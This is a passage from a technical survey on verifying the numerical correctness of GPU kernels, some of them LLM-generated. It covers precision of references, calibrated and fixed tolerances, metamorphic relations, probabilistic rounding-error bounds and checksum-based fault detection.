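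A reference labelled "fp32" may also compute its matrix products in TF32, which is less precise. *KernelBench-Verified* switches on TF32 in its PyTorch reference to match the speed that users normally get. If the same run supplies the correct answers, its matrix products have only TF32 precision. The setting also matters when the reference sets the minimum precision for candidates. *CuTeGen* (2026), which presents a system that generates kernels, excludes from its speed results any kernel that manual inspection showed to be faster because it computed less precisely than the reference. Under such a rule, switching on TF32 in the reference makes TF32 kernels acceptable.

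Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, computes each operation in fp64 on the CPU and rounds the result to the candidate's dtype before comparing. This rounding can exaggerate a kernel's error. If the exact result lies almost halfway between two neighbouring bf16 numbers, a correct kernel with a tiny error may round up where the reference rounds down. The two then differ by a full spacing, which can be 0.8 percent of the value, although the kernel's output is only about half that far from the unrounded fp64 result. Keeping the fp64 result unrounded therefore allows a tighter tolerance, but Sarkar leaves this for later work.

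An fp64 result isn't exact, but its errors are usually far too small to matter here. It can also be used to check the reference. *KernelAudit* (Li et al.) runs the reference PyTorch code in both the candidate's precision and fp64. If the two results differ too much, it treats the reference as too inaccurate to judge the candidate and gives no verdict on the candidate's outputs.

When a team checks each new kernel only against the production kernel it replaces, small errors can add up over time. After ten replacements, each tested with a tolerance of 1 percent, the last version can differ from the first by about 10 percent even though every test passed. Comparing every version against the original reference avoids this.

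### When the reference is less accurate than the kernel

RMSNorm is a common operation in language models. It divides each row of numbers by its root mean square and multiplies the result by learned weights. Shi looked at the version in Liger-Kernel, LinkedIn's library of Triton kernels for training language models, and gives three values for one element of the gradient with respect to the input:

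| Computation | Value |
|---|---|
| Liger kernel, bf16 | 0.00146484 |
| fp64 reference | about 0.00146491 |
| PyTorch reference, bf16 | 0.0018158 |

The Liger value is 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁰, the bf16 number nearest to the fp64 result, so no bf16 kernel could do better. PyTorch's value is 24 percent too large and 46 bf16 numbers away. By default, PyTorch's comparison function, `assert_close`, allows a difference of about 0.00004 here. The actual difference is 0.00035, so `assert_close` rejects the Liger kernel.

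The error probably comes from cancellation. Let s be the root mean square of the row x, N its length, w the weights and g the incoming gradient. Then

dxᵢ = (wᵢgᵢ − xᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼgⱼxⱼ / (N s²)) / s

If the two terms in the bracket are nearly equal, their difference is small but still contains the rounding errors of both. Between 0.125 and 0.25, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding one term to bf16 before the subtraction can shift it by up to 0.0005. When s is near 1, a shift of that size is more than enough to explain PyTorch's error. A kernel that subtracts in fp32 and rounds only when it stores the result avoids the problem.

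Comparing a kernel with a PyTorch reference in the same dtype often flags correct kernels as wrong. Shi ran correct Liger kernels 1,680 times against such references, and 404 runs (24.0 percent) failed under the `assert_close` defaults. Of those failures, 320 came from RMSNorm and rotary embeddings (which encode a word's position by rotating pairs of numbers) in bf16 and fp16, where every run failed. The false alarm rate was 22.6 percent for Unsloth, another library of training kernels, and 100 percent for vLLM's Mamba2 kernels. Shi counted a kernel as correct if it followed the precision plan Shi wrote for it, so these rates depend on the plans being right.

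A reference in the same dtype can even favour the faulty version of a kernel. Liger-Kernel's pull request 1433 repaired a kernel that multiplies by a weight matrix and then measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The old version kept the matrix product in the input's low precision. Shi ran both versions on 200 inputs, with a tolerance calibrated beforehand against PyTorch. The check rejected the repaired kernel on 101 inputs, and on the remaining 99 it rejected the faulty kernel only once. Presumably PyTorch's low-precision code rounds in the same place as the faulty kernel did. With the tolerance calibrated against fp64 instead, the check rejected only the faulty kernel on 65 inputs, up from one, but it still rejected the repaired kernel on 82, so a better reference doesn't make up for a badly chosen tolerance.

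### Accuracy and parity

In the RMSNorm example, the Liger kernel is clearly better if the goal is accuracy, meaning closeness to the exact mathematical result. If the goal is parity with a trusted implementation, the kernel should perform the same rounding steps as that implementation, including any that lose accuracy, so the Liger value could be wrong.

Liger-Kernel's pull request 986, merged in December 2025, changed the library's GEGLU kernel to match Hugging Face's rounding, even though this made it slightly less accurate. GEGLU takes two numbers a and b and returns GELU(a) × b, where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. Hugging Face, whose library contains the code of many published models, rounds an intermediate value, most likely GELU(a), to the low-precision format. The old Liger kernel left that rounding out. Suppose GELU(a) is 1.003 and b is 1.5, so the exact product is 1.5045. Rounding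 only the product to bf16 gives 1.5078. Rounding GELU(a) first gives 1, and the product becomes 1.5, which is further from the exact value. LinkedIn's *Liger Kernel* (2024) describes the library's operations, including RMSNorm, as "Hugging Face Compatible", so the change fits the project's aims.

The verdict on this change depends on the reference. With tolerances calibrated against PyTorch, Shi's comparison rejected the old kernel and accepted the new one on 74 of 80 inputs. With tolerances calibrated against fp64, this happened on none of them, and the comparison rejected the new kernel on 19.

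Parity is the right goal for someone reproducing a published model, because the model's weights come from training with particular rounding and its published scores come from particular code. Matching the original step by step also makes it easier to find out why a ported model behaves differently. Parity also matters between the two programs of a reinforcement learning system, for the reason given earlier. A team training a new model from scratch has no original to match, so accuracy is usually the better goal.

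Parity can also require using the same formula as the model. The exact GELU multiplies x by the normal distribution function, but Google's Gemma 4 uses an approximation based on tanh, so mlx_native's *gelu.rs* implements the approximation too. At x = −3, the exact function gives −0.00405 and the approximation gives −0.00364, a difference of 10 percent. A tester checking a Gemma 4 kernel therefore has to compute the tanh formula in fp64 rather than the exact formula.

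Shah and Shrestha require a kernel that replaces a specific PyTorch module to match its special values too. If the module returns a NaN and the replacement returns an ordinary number, they count the replacement as wrong, even if the new behaviour is arguably better. This rule is reasonable for a drop-in replacement, because other code may rely on the NaN to detect a failure. It would be harder to defend for a new operation whose specification doesn't cover NaNs.

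To check parity, a tester needs to know where the trusted code rounds. Modular's *gated group rmsnorm*, the documentation of a kernel that fuses four operations from a Hugging Face model, notes the number format next to the steps of the formula. Parity is still hard to check without also fixing the order of additions. If a value lies close to a rounding boundary, a harmless reordering can push it across, and the intermediate rounding then turns a tiny difference into the full gap between adjacent representable numbers. This is why Shi's tool, numoracle, could not distinguish the two GEGLU versions even in its parity mode.

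### Comparing several implementations

A new operation may have no trusted implementation. Developers can instead compare several untrusted ones and investigate when they disagree. CRADLE (Pham, Lutellier and colleagues, 2019) did this for deep learning libraries. It ran the same neural networks on different backends, the libraries that do the underlying arithmetic, and treated inconsistent results as signs of a bug. Later tools such as FreeFuzz and NablaFuzz generate library calls and compare backends or check known relations between outputs.

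Sarkar cites benchmarking by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues in which seven tools of this kind together caught only 6.5 percent of real bugs. These tools test library functions rather than individual kernels, and they may miss a bug because they never try the input that triggers it, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the comparison itself works.

Agreement between implementations is useful evidence only if they are independent. PyTorch calls cuBLAS for matrix products, so if a candidate also calls cuBLAS, the test largely compares cuBLAS with itself. Running the same kernel on different hardware has a similar weakness. Sarkar tested 26 kernels against the fp64 reference on five types of NVIDIA GPU. On all five, the 16 correct kernels passed and the 10 faulty ones failed. One faulty kernel computes GELU without its factor of 0.5. It returns roughly the same wrong numbers on every GPU,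 so comparing the GPUs with each other would not have revealed the fault. Comparing GPUs from different vendors is better suited to finding differences between compilers and their mathematical functions, as Zahid, Laguna and Le did for NVIDIA and AMD in 2024.

### Metamorphic relations

A tester can also run only the candidate, without knowing the correct result for any input. The tester runs it on two or more related inputs and checks a relation that the correct outputs must satisfy, called a metamorphic relation. For example, adding the same constant to every number in a row leaves its softmax unchanged, because this multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A matrix product is linear, so A(B₁ + B₂) must equal AB₁ + AB₂.

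The softmax relation can expose a wrong mask value, like the one in GEAK's kernel for the mean of exp(x). Suppose a softmax kernel processes a row of three zeros in a block of four places and fills the spare place with 0 instead of −∞. It returns 0.25 for each element instead of 0.333. If the tester adds 5 to each element of the row, the spare place stays at 0 and hardly contributes to the denominator, so the kernel returns 0.3326. The two outputs should be equal.

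Other faults satisfy the relation. A softmax kernel passes even if it returns only zeros or writes every output one position too far along. Checking linearity also misses some faults, because a matrix product that skips the last 50 terms of each sum is still linear.

Sarkar planted nine faults in otherwise correct kernels, and they come down to seven kinds. The fp64 reference exposed all nine and raised no alarm on the 15 correct kernels, although this is a single-author preprint with faults the author chose. Working through one natural relation for each kind on paper gives a worse result:

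| Planted fault | Relation | Does it expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax fills spare places with 0 | Adding a constant changes nothing | Yes, if there are spare places |
| GELU lacks its factor of 0.5 | f(x) − f(−x) = x | Yes, the result is 2x |
| RMSNorm lacks the square root | Doubling the row changes almost nothing | Yes, the output halves |
| SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), uses sigmoid(2x) | f(x) − f(−x) = x | No |
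| LeakyReLU has slope 0.1 instead of 0.01 | f(2x) = 2f(x) | No |
| Matrix product keeps only the last tile | Linearity | No |
| Attention omits its scale factor | Reordering keys and values together changes nothing | No |

A better relation is that multiplying a matrix by the identity should return the same matrix. Checking this exposes the product that keeps only its last tile. But to catch the wrong slope and the missing scale factor, the tester has to know at least one correct value, because these bugs are wrong constants in formulas that otherwise have the right structure.

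Rounding can make a correct softmax kernel violate the relation. If the tester adds 100 to a bf16 input of 0.3, the sum rounds to 100.5, because neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart there. The row has then changed by more than a constant. Small whole numbers avoid this because bf16 represents them exactly. Like a comparison with a reference, a metamorphic test covers only the inputs it tries, as *LARK* (2026) notes.

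### When the reference is wrong too

A production kernel can be wrong even just after a repair. In August 2025, vLLM's developers fixed the Mamba2 memory offset described earlier, but the kernel still mishandled the stored state of a sequence that began inside one chunk of the input and continued into the next. They fixed this second fault four weeks later. On inputs with this layout, Shi found errors in 83 of 90 runs of the kernel after the first repair and in none after the second. Anyone using the kernel as a reference between the two repairs would have rejected a correct replacement on such inputs and accepted one with the same fault.

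Mistakes that are only in the reference tend to be found, because they cause false alarms that somebody investigates. In Shi's work, for example, an early precision plan described a bf16 product as an fp32 one, and correcting the plan removed the resulting false alarms. A mistake shared by the candidate and the reference causes no such alarm, so it can go unnoticed.

A language model that writes both the kernel and the reference can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a model gets the formula wrong on one task in ten. If the reference is independent and has the same error rate, both will be wrong on about one task in a hundred, and seldom in the same way. If the model repeats its mistake in the reference, both can be wrong on close to one task in ten, and all of those kernels pass. Formal proofs have the same problem. *LARK* describes a system in which an agent writes both the kernel and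 its formal specification, and the proof assumes the specification is correct, so the developers test the specification separately.

A small example worked by hand can show whether the reference uses the right formula. For the row (3, 4), with all weights equal to 1, the mean square is 12.5 and RMSNorm gives about 0.849 and 1.131, while the version without the square root gives 0.24 and 0.32. Computing the reference more precisely can't reveal this error. Shi recomputed the fp64 references with 100-digit arithmetic, which shows only whether fp64 was precise enough.

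## Fixed and calibrated tolerances

A tester with a good reference still has to decide how large a difference to accept. Most projects hard-code two tolerances, atol and rtol, and apply them to every input. Some testers instead set the tolerance by measuring how much correct kernels differ from the reference, or by calculating the expected rounding error from the number format.

### What atol and rtol each do

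In the rule |o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|, the changeover from atol to rtol comes at |r| = atol/rtol, where the two terms are equal. PyTorch gives `assert_close` these defaults:

| dtype | rtol | atol | rtol in unit roundoffs | Output size at which the terms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 0.0006 |
| fp16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 0.01 |
| fp32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 22 | 7.7 |
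| fp64 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 900 million | 1 |

For an fp32 output of 1, `atol` provides 88 percent of the allowance, but for a bf16 output of 1 it provides almost none. If the tensors have different dtypes, `assert_close` uses the larger `rtol` and the larger `atol`, so comparing a bf16 kernel with an fp64 reference doesn't reduce the allowance.

A check with a fixed atol can miss large relative errors in outputs much smaller than the atol. If the correct fp32 output is 10⁻⁶, the defaults accept anything from −9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That range includes zero, numbers with the wrong sign, and a result eleven times the correct value. The all-zero softmax passed KernelBench's check for the same reason.

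Setting atol to zero would make the test reject correct kernels on sums that nearly cancel, where the rounding error can be large compared with the result. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's library for running trained models, had tests that used only a relative tolerance, and they failed so often for this reason that its developers added an absolute one, as *Update tolerance of provider tests to fix flaky tests* explains. Their default atol for bf16 is 0.02, 2,000 times PyTorch's. Under that default, a kernel that returns zero passes wherever the correct output is within about 0.02 of zero.

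### Other measures of the difference

Some tests count the difference in units in the last place (ulp), the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. This measure adjusts to the size of the output, but near zero it can give a huge count for a tiny error. If a sum should be exactly 0 and a correct fp32 kernel returns 10⁻⁸, the two values are about 840 million representable numbers apart. *DirectML Operator Tolerance Conformance*, which covers Microsoft's machine-learning interface for GPUs, gives the logarithm near x = 1 as a case where both relative and ulp tolerances work poorly. It concludes that no single measure works for every operation.

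AMD's *include/ck_tile/host/check_err.hpp Source File* combines two measures for FP8. By default, an element passes if it is within 0.1 of the reference or at most one representable number away. The first condition keeps small errors near zero from failing the check, but it also prevents the check from distinguishing values with magnitude below 0.1 from zero.

Other measures summarise the whole output in one number. In the tests for rocBLAS, AMD's linear algebra library, *norm.hpp* divides the norm of the difference by the norm of the matrix. A norm is a measure of overall size, such as the square root of the sum of squares. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two outputs, treated as vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Some tests also let a small share of the elements fail.

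These measures can hide one badly wrong element. Suppose the correct output is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of ones, and the kernel returns 0 in one position:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest error | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.000001 |
| Norm of the difference / norm of the reference | 0.001 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9999995 |
| Share of wrong elements | 0.0001% |

Only the largest error shows that something is wrong. Even if the kernel leaves the entire last column at zero, the cosine similarity is still 0.9995. Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so the GELU kernel without its factor of 0.5 would get a perfect score.

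A kernel that averages its results before returning them can hide errors. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, has one value per row, but training code normally uses the mean. Shi planted two rounding faults that changed only the per-row losses, and none of the checks caught either fault when the kernel returned the mean. When the kernel returned every row's loss, Shi's own tool, numoracle, detected one fault in 138 of 240 runs and the other in 157 of 240, but the fixed tolerances still missed both.

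Averaging the errors is better than checking each element at finding small errors that all go in the same direction, because ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel in the average. A kernel that truncates each output instead of rounding it might pass the check on every element and still have a suspicious mean error. The mean error also needs a tolerance, because correct kernels can be biased too. One correct Unsloth kernel deviated from the fp64 reference in the same direction in all of Shi's runs.

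### How tolerances become looser

When a correct kernel fails a test, raising the tolerance is usually the quickest fix. In PyTorch's *Relaxes tolerance on ROCm test_noncontiguous_samples_matmul*, a matrix multiplication test on AMD GPUs failed because of one element out of ten. The gradient should have been −1.458473, and the GPU returned a value 0.0000123 away from it. The defaults allow

10⁻⁵ + 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.458 ≈ 0.0000119,

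so the element missed by about 3 percent. The developers raised atol tenfold, to 10⁻⁴, and the test now accepts errors more than eight times as large as the one that caused the failure.

Shi searched the complete histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, up to 1 October 2026, for test changes of this kind. An automatic detector found 247 candidates. It classified 125 as loosening a tolerance and 70 as tightening one, with 13 counted in both groups. It classified the other 65 as replacing a fixed number with a formula. To estimate the detector's accuracy, Shi checked 40 reported loosenings and 40 reported tightenings against the code. OpenAI's Codex judged each report first, and a human reviewed all 80. The check confirmed 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings. Applying these rates to the full counts gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

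This ratio doesn't show that the loosenings were mistakes, since some tolerances start out too strict. But developers have more reason to fix a tolerance that is too strict than one that is too loose, because a false alarm blocks other people's work until somebody deals with it, while a loose tolerance causes no test failures.

vLLM's Mamba2 test uses absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5, so if the correct output is 1, anything from 0 to 2 passes. An output of zero passes whenever the correct value is at most 1 in magnitude, and an output with the correct magnitude but the wrong sign passes if that magnitude is at most a third. The kernel processes sequences in fixed-size chunks, and it used the wrong memory offset whenever a sequence with a stored initial state began inside a chunk longer than one tile.

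The loose tolerance was probably not the main reason the test missed this fault. When Shi replayed the faulty kernel on inputs that trigger the fault, a tolerance of 0.5 still caught it in 75 of 80 runs. The original test compared only one channel of one head (an attention-like unit) in the output, and it had no bf16 case for sequences of different lengths batched together. The developers widened the test's coverage and tightened its tolerance in the same change, and tightening the tolerance alone might not have exposed the fault.

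Liger-Kernel's bf16 test for a SwiGLU layer, a common building block of language models, uses an even larger atol of 10⁴. Neighbouring bf16 numbers just under a million are 4,096 apart, so if the layer's outputs are that large, the test allows an error of two or three steps. If the outputs are near 1, the test accepts a layer that returns only zeros.

### Calibration on correct runs

A tester can set a tolerance from the measured errors of a kernel known to be correct, instead of guessing. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) does this separately for each operation and dtype. It records the correct kernel's largest absolute error against an fp64 reference in each run, then sets atol to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

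The hand-picked tolerances were much too loose for these inputs. Calibration lowered the absolute tolerance (atol) for fp16 attention from 0.05 to 0.0000229, a factor of 2,184. It lowered atol by a factor of 55 for fp32 matrix multiplication and by a factor of 7 for fp32 LayerNorm.

Sarkar then applied the new tolerances to seven faulty kernels that had correct counterparts. The new tolerances detected the fault in 2,034 of 2,467 test cases (82.4 percent), up from 1,805 (73.2 percent) with the old ones. False alarms rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 cases with correct kernels. Much of the improvement came from softmax kernels with a wrong mask. For one of them, detection in fp16 rose from 62 to 145 of 219 cases. Detection of the GELU kernel without its factor of 0.5 stayed at 181 of 188 cases in fp16, because its errors were large enough for the old tolerance to catch.

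Shah and Shrestha object that this method requires known-correct runs for every operation. A tester cannot calibrate the tolerance for a new operation that nobody has implemented correctly yet.

Calibrated tolerances also have to work on new inputs, but Sarkar scored them on the same runs that had produced them, all on one GPU model. Shi calibrated the rule on ten draws of normally distributed numbers at one shape per operation, then tested it on runs that added other shapes, distributions with more extreme values, and inputs with a few channels scaled up by 20. The rule rejected correct kernels in 32 percent of runs for Liger-Kernel, 31 percent for Unsloth and 41 percent for vLLM. When Shi calibrated on the evaluation inputs themselves, as Sarkar had done, these rates fell to between 2 and 5 percent.

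These figures come from Sarkar, who proposed a competing method, and the 31 to 41 percent rate depends partly on how narrow the calibration was. The test runs covered several shapes and three kinds of input values, so a tester who calibrated that broadly would probably get fewer false alarms. The comparison used PyTorch in the kernel's own dtype as the reference, but other versions of the rule, including one with an fp64 reference, still rejected 23 to 54 percent of correct runs.

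A tolerance calibrated on one set of inputs works poorly on others because absolute rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation. Doubling both matrices in a product makes every error four times as large, and a safety factor of 1.5 doesn't cover doubling even one of them. Longer sums also accumulate more error.

Sarkar's tolerance for fp16 attention is 1.5 × 2⁻¹⁶, only 1.5 times the gap between neighbouring fp16 numbers from 1/64 to 1/32. Above 1/32 the gap is at least 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.0000305, which is larger than the tolerance. A correct kernel therefore fails if even one output above 1/32 rounds to a neighbour of the reference value. If this is rare in the calibration runs, the 95th percentile excludes it, but it is more likely to happen in a larger tensor. Sarkar suggests adding a relative term, which would help.

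A tester can use the largest error instead of a percentile. For example, *thresholds*, from the American climate-modelling laboratory NOAA GFDL, records the range of values over repeated trials and multiplies the largest possible difference between any two trials by a factor the user chooses. This should give fewer false alarms, but it has the same weakness if the trials leave out difficult inputs.

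### A tolerance from the format and the length of the sum

ROCm, AMD's software platform for its GPUs, includes a kernel library called aiter. Some of aiter's tests had a fixed atol of 100. These were tests for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A proposal that Shi describes would replace that number with a formula:

rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K·u_acc)

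atol = f · 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ · max(u_c, 2u_o, K·u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the compute, output and accumulator formats, K is the number of terms in each sum, and f is a safety factor. The power of two in the second line is the largest reference output, rounded down to a power of two. AMD's Composable Kernel library already has functions that calculate tolerances in nearly the same way.

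Take a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16, with an fp32 accumulator, a bf16 output and f = 1. The terms are

- u_c = u_o = 2⁻⁸
- K·u_acc = 4,096 × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹²

so the bf16 roundings dominate and rtol is 2⁻⁸, about 0.004. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the outputs lie near 1,024 and the largest is roughly 1,100, which rounds down to 1,024. This makes atol 1,024 × 2⁻⁷ = 8. An output of 1,024 may therefore be off by 8 + 4 = 12. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 8 apart in this range, so the check accepts a difference of one step and rejects a difference of two, which seems about right.

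The formula works much worse for the fp32 matrix-vector task with sums of 2²⁰ products. K·u_acc is 2⁻⁴, and the total allowance is about 32,768 for outputs near 262,144. The correct textbook kernel has an error of 53.5 and passes easily, but a kernel that skips an eighth of the products also passes.

The allowance is so wide because K·u_acc covers the worst case, in which every addition makes the largest possible error in the same direction. Errors usually cancel in part, so Shah and Shrestha let the tolerance grow with the square root of the length, as 4ε√N × scale. If ε is the unit roundoff and the scale is the size of the outputs, this gives 64 for the same task. That tolerance still accepts the textbook kernel, but a kernel can now skip only about 256 products and still pass, instead of 131,072.

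*KernelBench-Verified* justifies its fp32 tolerance of 10⁻³ by assuming that rounding error grows with the square root of the number of terms. It estimates an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a sum of a million numbers and up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ for several operations in a row. Both estimates are twice as large as they should be because they use 2⁻²³ as the unit roundoff instead of 2⁻²⁴. With the correct value, the error of the single sum stays below 10⁻⁴, but the error of several operations in a row can still exceed it. Lowering the benchmark's tolerance to 10⁻⁴ mainly excluded tasks with large reductions, which raised the average speedup without making any kernel faster.

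Using the largest output to set atol has a drawback too. In bf16, a single output of 1,024 raises atol to 8 for the whole tensor, so if all the other outputs are near 1, the kernel can return zeros for them and pass. The method does make sense for a matrix product, where an output near zero may be the difference of large terms.

For operations without long sums, the formula can be too strict. It rejected correct fp32 SwiGLU kernels in 54 of Shi's 80 runs with f = 1, probably because SwiGLU involves an exponential, a division and several multiplications, while the formula allows for little more than one rounding. A larger f would reduce these false alarms but also let more faults through.

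### One tolerance for easy and hard inputs

Shi compared three fixed rules on correct kernels and on 124 mutants from the three libraries. The reference was always PyTorch in the kernel's own dtype. A mutant counts as detected only if, on at least one input, the rule rejects the mutant and accepts the correct kernel.

| Rule | False alarms, Liger-Kernel | False alarms, Unsloth | False alarms, vLLM | Mutants detected |
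|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert_close` defaults | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% | 59 |
| atol = rtol = 10⁻² | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 76 |
| aiter formula, f = 1 | 3.3% | 8.7% | 96.9% | 83 |

The `assert_close` defaults reject every correct run of the vLLM kernels, so they can't detect any of the 44 vLLM mutants under this definition. A tolerance of 10⁻² almost never rejects a correct Liger or Unsloth kernel, but it misses 35 of their 80 mutants.

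The right tolerance can vary widely even for a single kernel. Shi emulated correct bf16 versions of the RMSNorm gradient on a CPU, with different orders of addition, and looked for the smallest tolerance, with atol = rtol, that accepted all of them. It was 0.00625 for normally distributed inputs and 0.125, 20 times as large, for rows of numbers very close to zero. When a row's root mean square is tiny, dividing by it magnifies every earlier rounding error, even though RMSNorm adds a small constant ε under the root to prevent division by zero.

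A tester who wants no false alarms on either kind of input has to use 0.125 for both. A gradient that should be 1 then passes anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25, although on ordinary inputs a correct kernel would stay between 0.9875 and 1.0125. Shi also tried 400 tuned settings, and none avoided this trade-off. Separate tolerances for each kind of input would help, but the tester would have to calibrate each one and know in advance which kinds of input will occur. The inputs that need the largest tolerance also depend on the reference, and they changed when Shi compared the same kernels with fp64.

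Leaving out the near-zero rows would allow the smaller tolerance, but some faults are visible only in those rows. For example, adding ε in the wrong place changes a kernel's outputs by orders of magnitude on rows whose mean square is close to ε, but by only about one part in a million on ordinary rows, which is far less than bf16 can represent.

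## Tolerances computed from rounding-error analysis

A tester can calculate the tolerance from the test input instead of using the same tolerance for easy and hard inputs. Rounding-error analysis uses the formula and the number formats to bound how far each output element of a correct kernel can be from its exact value.

### The worst case for one dot product

A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the products. Matrix multiplication consists of many dot products. Let s be the exact value of x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ and ŝ the value the kernel computes.

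Each rounding multiplies a number by some factor 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. If the kernel adds from left to right, the first product goes through one multiplication and n − 1 additions, so it picks up n such factors. Later products pick up fewer, and in any other order of addition no product picks up more than n. As long as nu is below 1, n factors multiplied together differ from 1 by at most γₙ = nu/(1 − nu). This gives the classical bound

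|ŝ − s| ≤ γₙ · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

For 4,096 terms in fp32, nu is 2⁻¹² and γₙ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A correct kernel's error stays within this bound for any summation order, unless numbers overflow or underflow. If the kernel did all its arithmetic in bf16, nu would reach 1 at 256 terms, the same length at which the bf16 loop of ones stalled, and the bound would no longer apply.

### Rounding errors as random numbers

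Because rounding errors usually cancel in part, Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, treat the δs as independent random numbers with mean zero. The total error then grows like the distance covered in a random walk, with the square root of the number of steps. They replace γₙ with

γ̃ₙ(λ) = exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n·u

and prove that under these assumptions the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). The tester chooses λ, and a larger λ gives a wider but safer bound. For 4,096 terms in fp32, √n·u is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. With λ = 6, the bound fails with a probability of at most about 1 in 8,000, and it is a tenth of the worst case.

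| Terms in the sum (fp32) | Worst case, γₙ | √n·u | 6√n·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4,096 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,048,576 | 6.7 × 10⁻² | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

In practice even λ = 1 is usually enough. Higham and Mary computed 5,000 dot products of vectors with entries between 0 and 1, and only one exceeded the bound for λ = 1, by about 2 percent. The improvement matters most in low precision. For 1,000 terms in fp16, γₙ is 0.95, too large to guarantee even one correct digit, but the errors they measured were only about 0.01.

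For very short sums, the worst-case bound can be smaller than the probabilistic one. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives a similar probabilistic bound and puts the crossover at about 80 terms for an accepted failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶. That probability requires a factor of about 8.7 in front of √n, and 8.7√n is smaller than n only from about 76 terms on.

### Sums that nearly cancel

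Both bounds multiply their factor by |x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|, which measures the size of the terms rather than the size of the result. If all the terms are positive, this sum equals the result. With 4,096 pairs of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum and the result are each about 1,024, and the bound for λ = 6 allows an error of about 0.023.

With standard normal inputs the terms have mixed signs. Their sizes add up to about 2,600, so the bound allows 0.06, but the result is typically around 64 and can happen to be 0.01. The allowance is then six times the result. The relative error is at most

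γ̃ₙ(λ) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|) / |x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ|

and the fraction has no upper limit, because the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero. No rtol can cover every such case. A tester can calculate the right scale for every element of a matrix product AB by multiplying the absolute values of A and B, which costs one more matrix multiplication.

For normal inputs the bound of 0.06 is too generous. The terms keep cancelling, so the running total stays small, each addition makes only a small error, and the final error is more likely to be around 0.0001. Higham and Mary, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, prove much smaller bounds for data with a mean at or near zero.

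### Where the random model fails

KernelBench's matrix-vector task sums 2²⁰ positive products. The bound for λ = 1 is 16, but the correct textbook kernel was off by as much as 53.5 because it rounds down more often than up. The bound for λ = 6 is 96, which covers that error. Higham and Mary saw the same effect when they added 10⁸ products of numbers between 0 and 1. From about a million terms on, the error grew faster than √n, so no fixed λ would have been enough for arbitrarily long sums.

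The model also fails when all the terms are the same. An fp16 total between 1,024 and 2,048 can only be a whole number. If a kernel keeps adding 1.25 to it, each addition loses 0.25, so 800 additions lose 200. Errors of the same size but random sign would typically add up to about 7. A tolerance that assumes random errors is therefore a poor match for constant test inputs, which are convenient because the right answer is obvious.

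### Checksums for one matrix product

Engineers use calculated thresholds to detect hardware faults in matrix multiplication. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a processor and corrupt the result without causing a crash. To catch such errors, the program sums each row of B, appends the sums to B as an extra column, and multiplies A by the extended matrix. In exact arithmetic, the extra column of the result equals the row sums of C = AB. For example, if A is the single row (1, 2) and B has the rows (3, 4) and (5, 6), then C is (13, 16). The row sums of B are 7 and 11, so the entry in the extra column is 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 = 29, which equals 13 + 16.

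Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly, so the check needs a threshold. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates one for each row of C from the mean, largest and smallest entries in the rows of A and B, then multiplies it by an error coefficient measured on the same type of hardware. For bf16 outputs the coefficient is about 2u at any matrix size, because the hardware adds in fp32 and rounds to bf16 only at the end.

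The check raised no false alarm in 100,000 trials per configuration. Its thresholds were 7 to 20 times the actual rounding difference in fp32 and fp64, and 48 to 158 times in bf16. An earlier method, A-ABFT, set thresholds about 160 to 4,200 times the actual difference. On Ascend 910B processors, fault-tolerant multiplication with the new thresholds took 12 percent longer than ordinary multiplication.

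Even these tighter thresholds allow large errors in single elements. In one bf16 test with 512 × 512 matrices of numbers between 0 and 1, the outputs would lie near 128 and the threshold for a row was 585. A row could therefore contain four zeros in place of correct outputs and still pass. This is acceptable because the method is meant to catch flips in the high exponent bits, which change a number by an enormous factor. In the tests on smaller matrices, it caught every flip in the top four exponent bits but at most 20 percent of flips in the lowest exponent bit, which double or halve a number. Gao and colleagues also describe a version that compares the sums before the kernel rounds its output. This version's thresholds can be about 1,000 times smaller, but the programmer has to build the comparison into the kernel.

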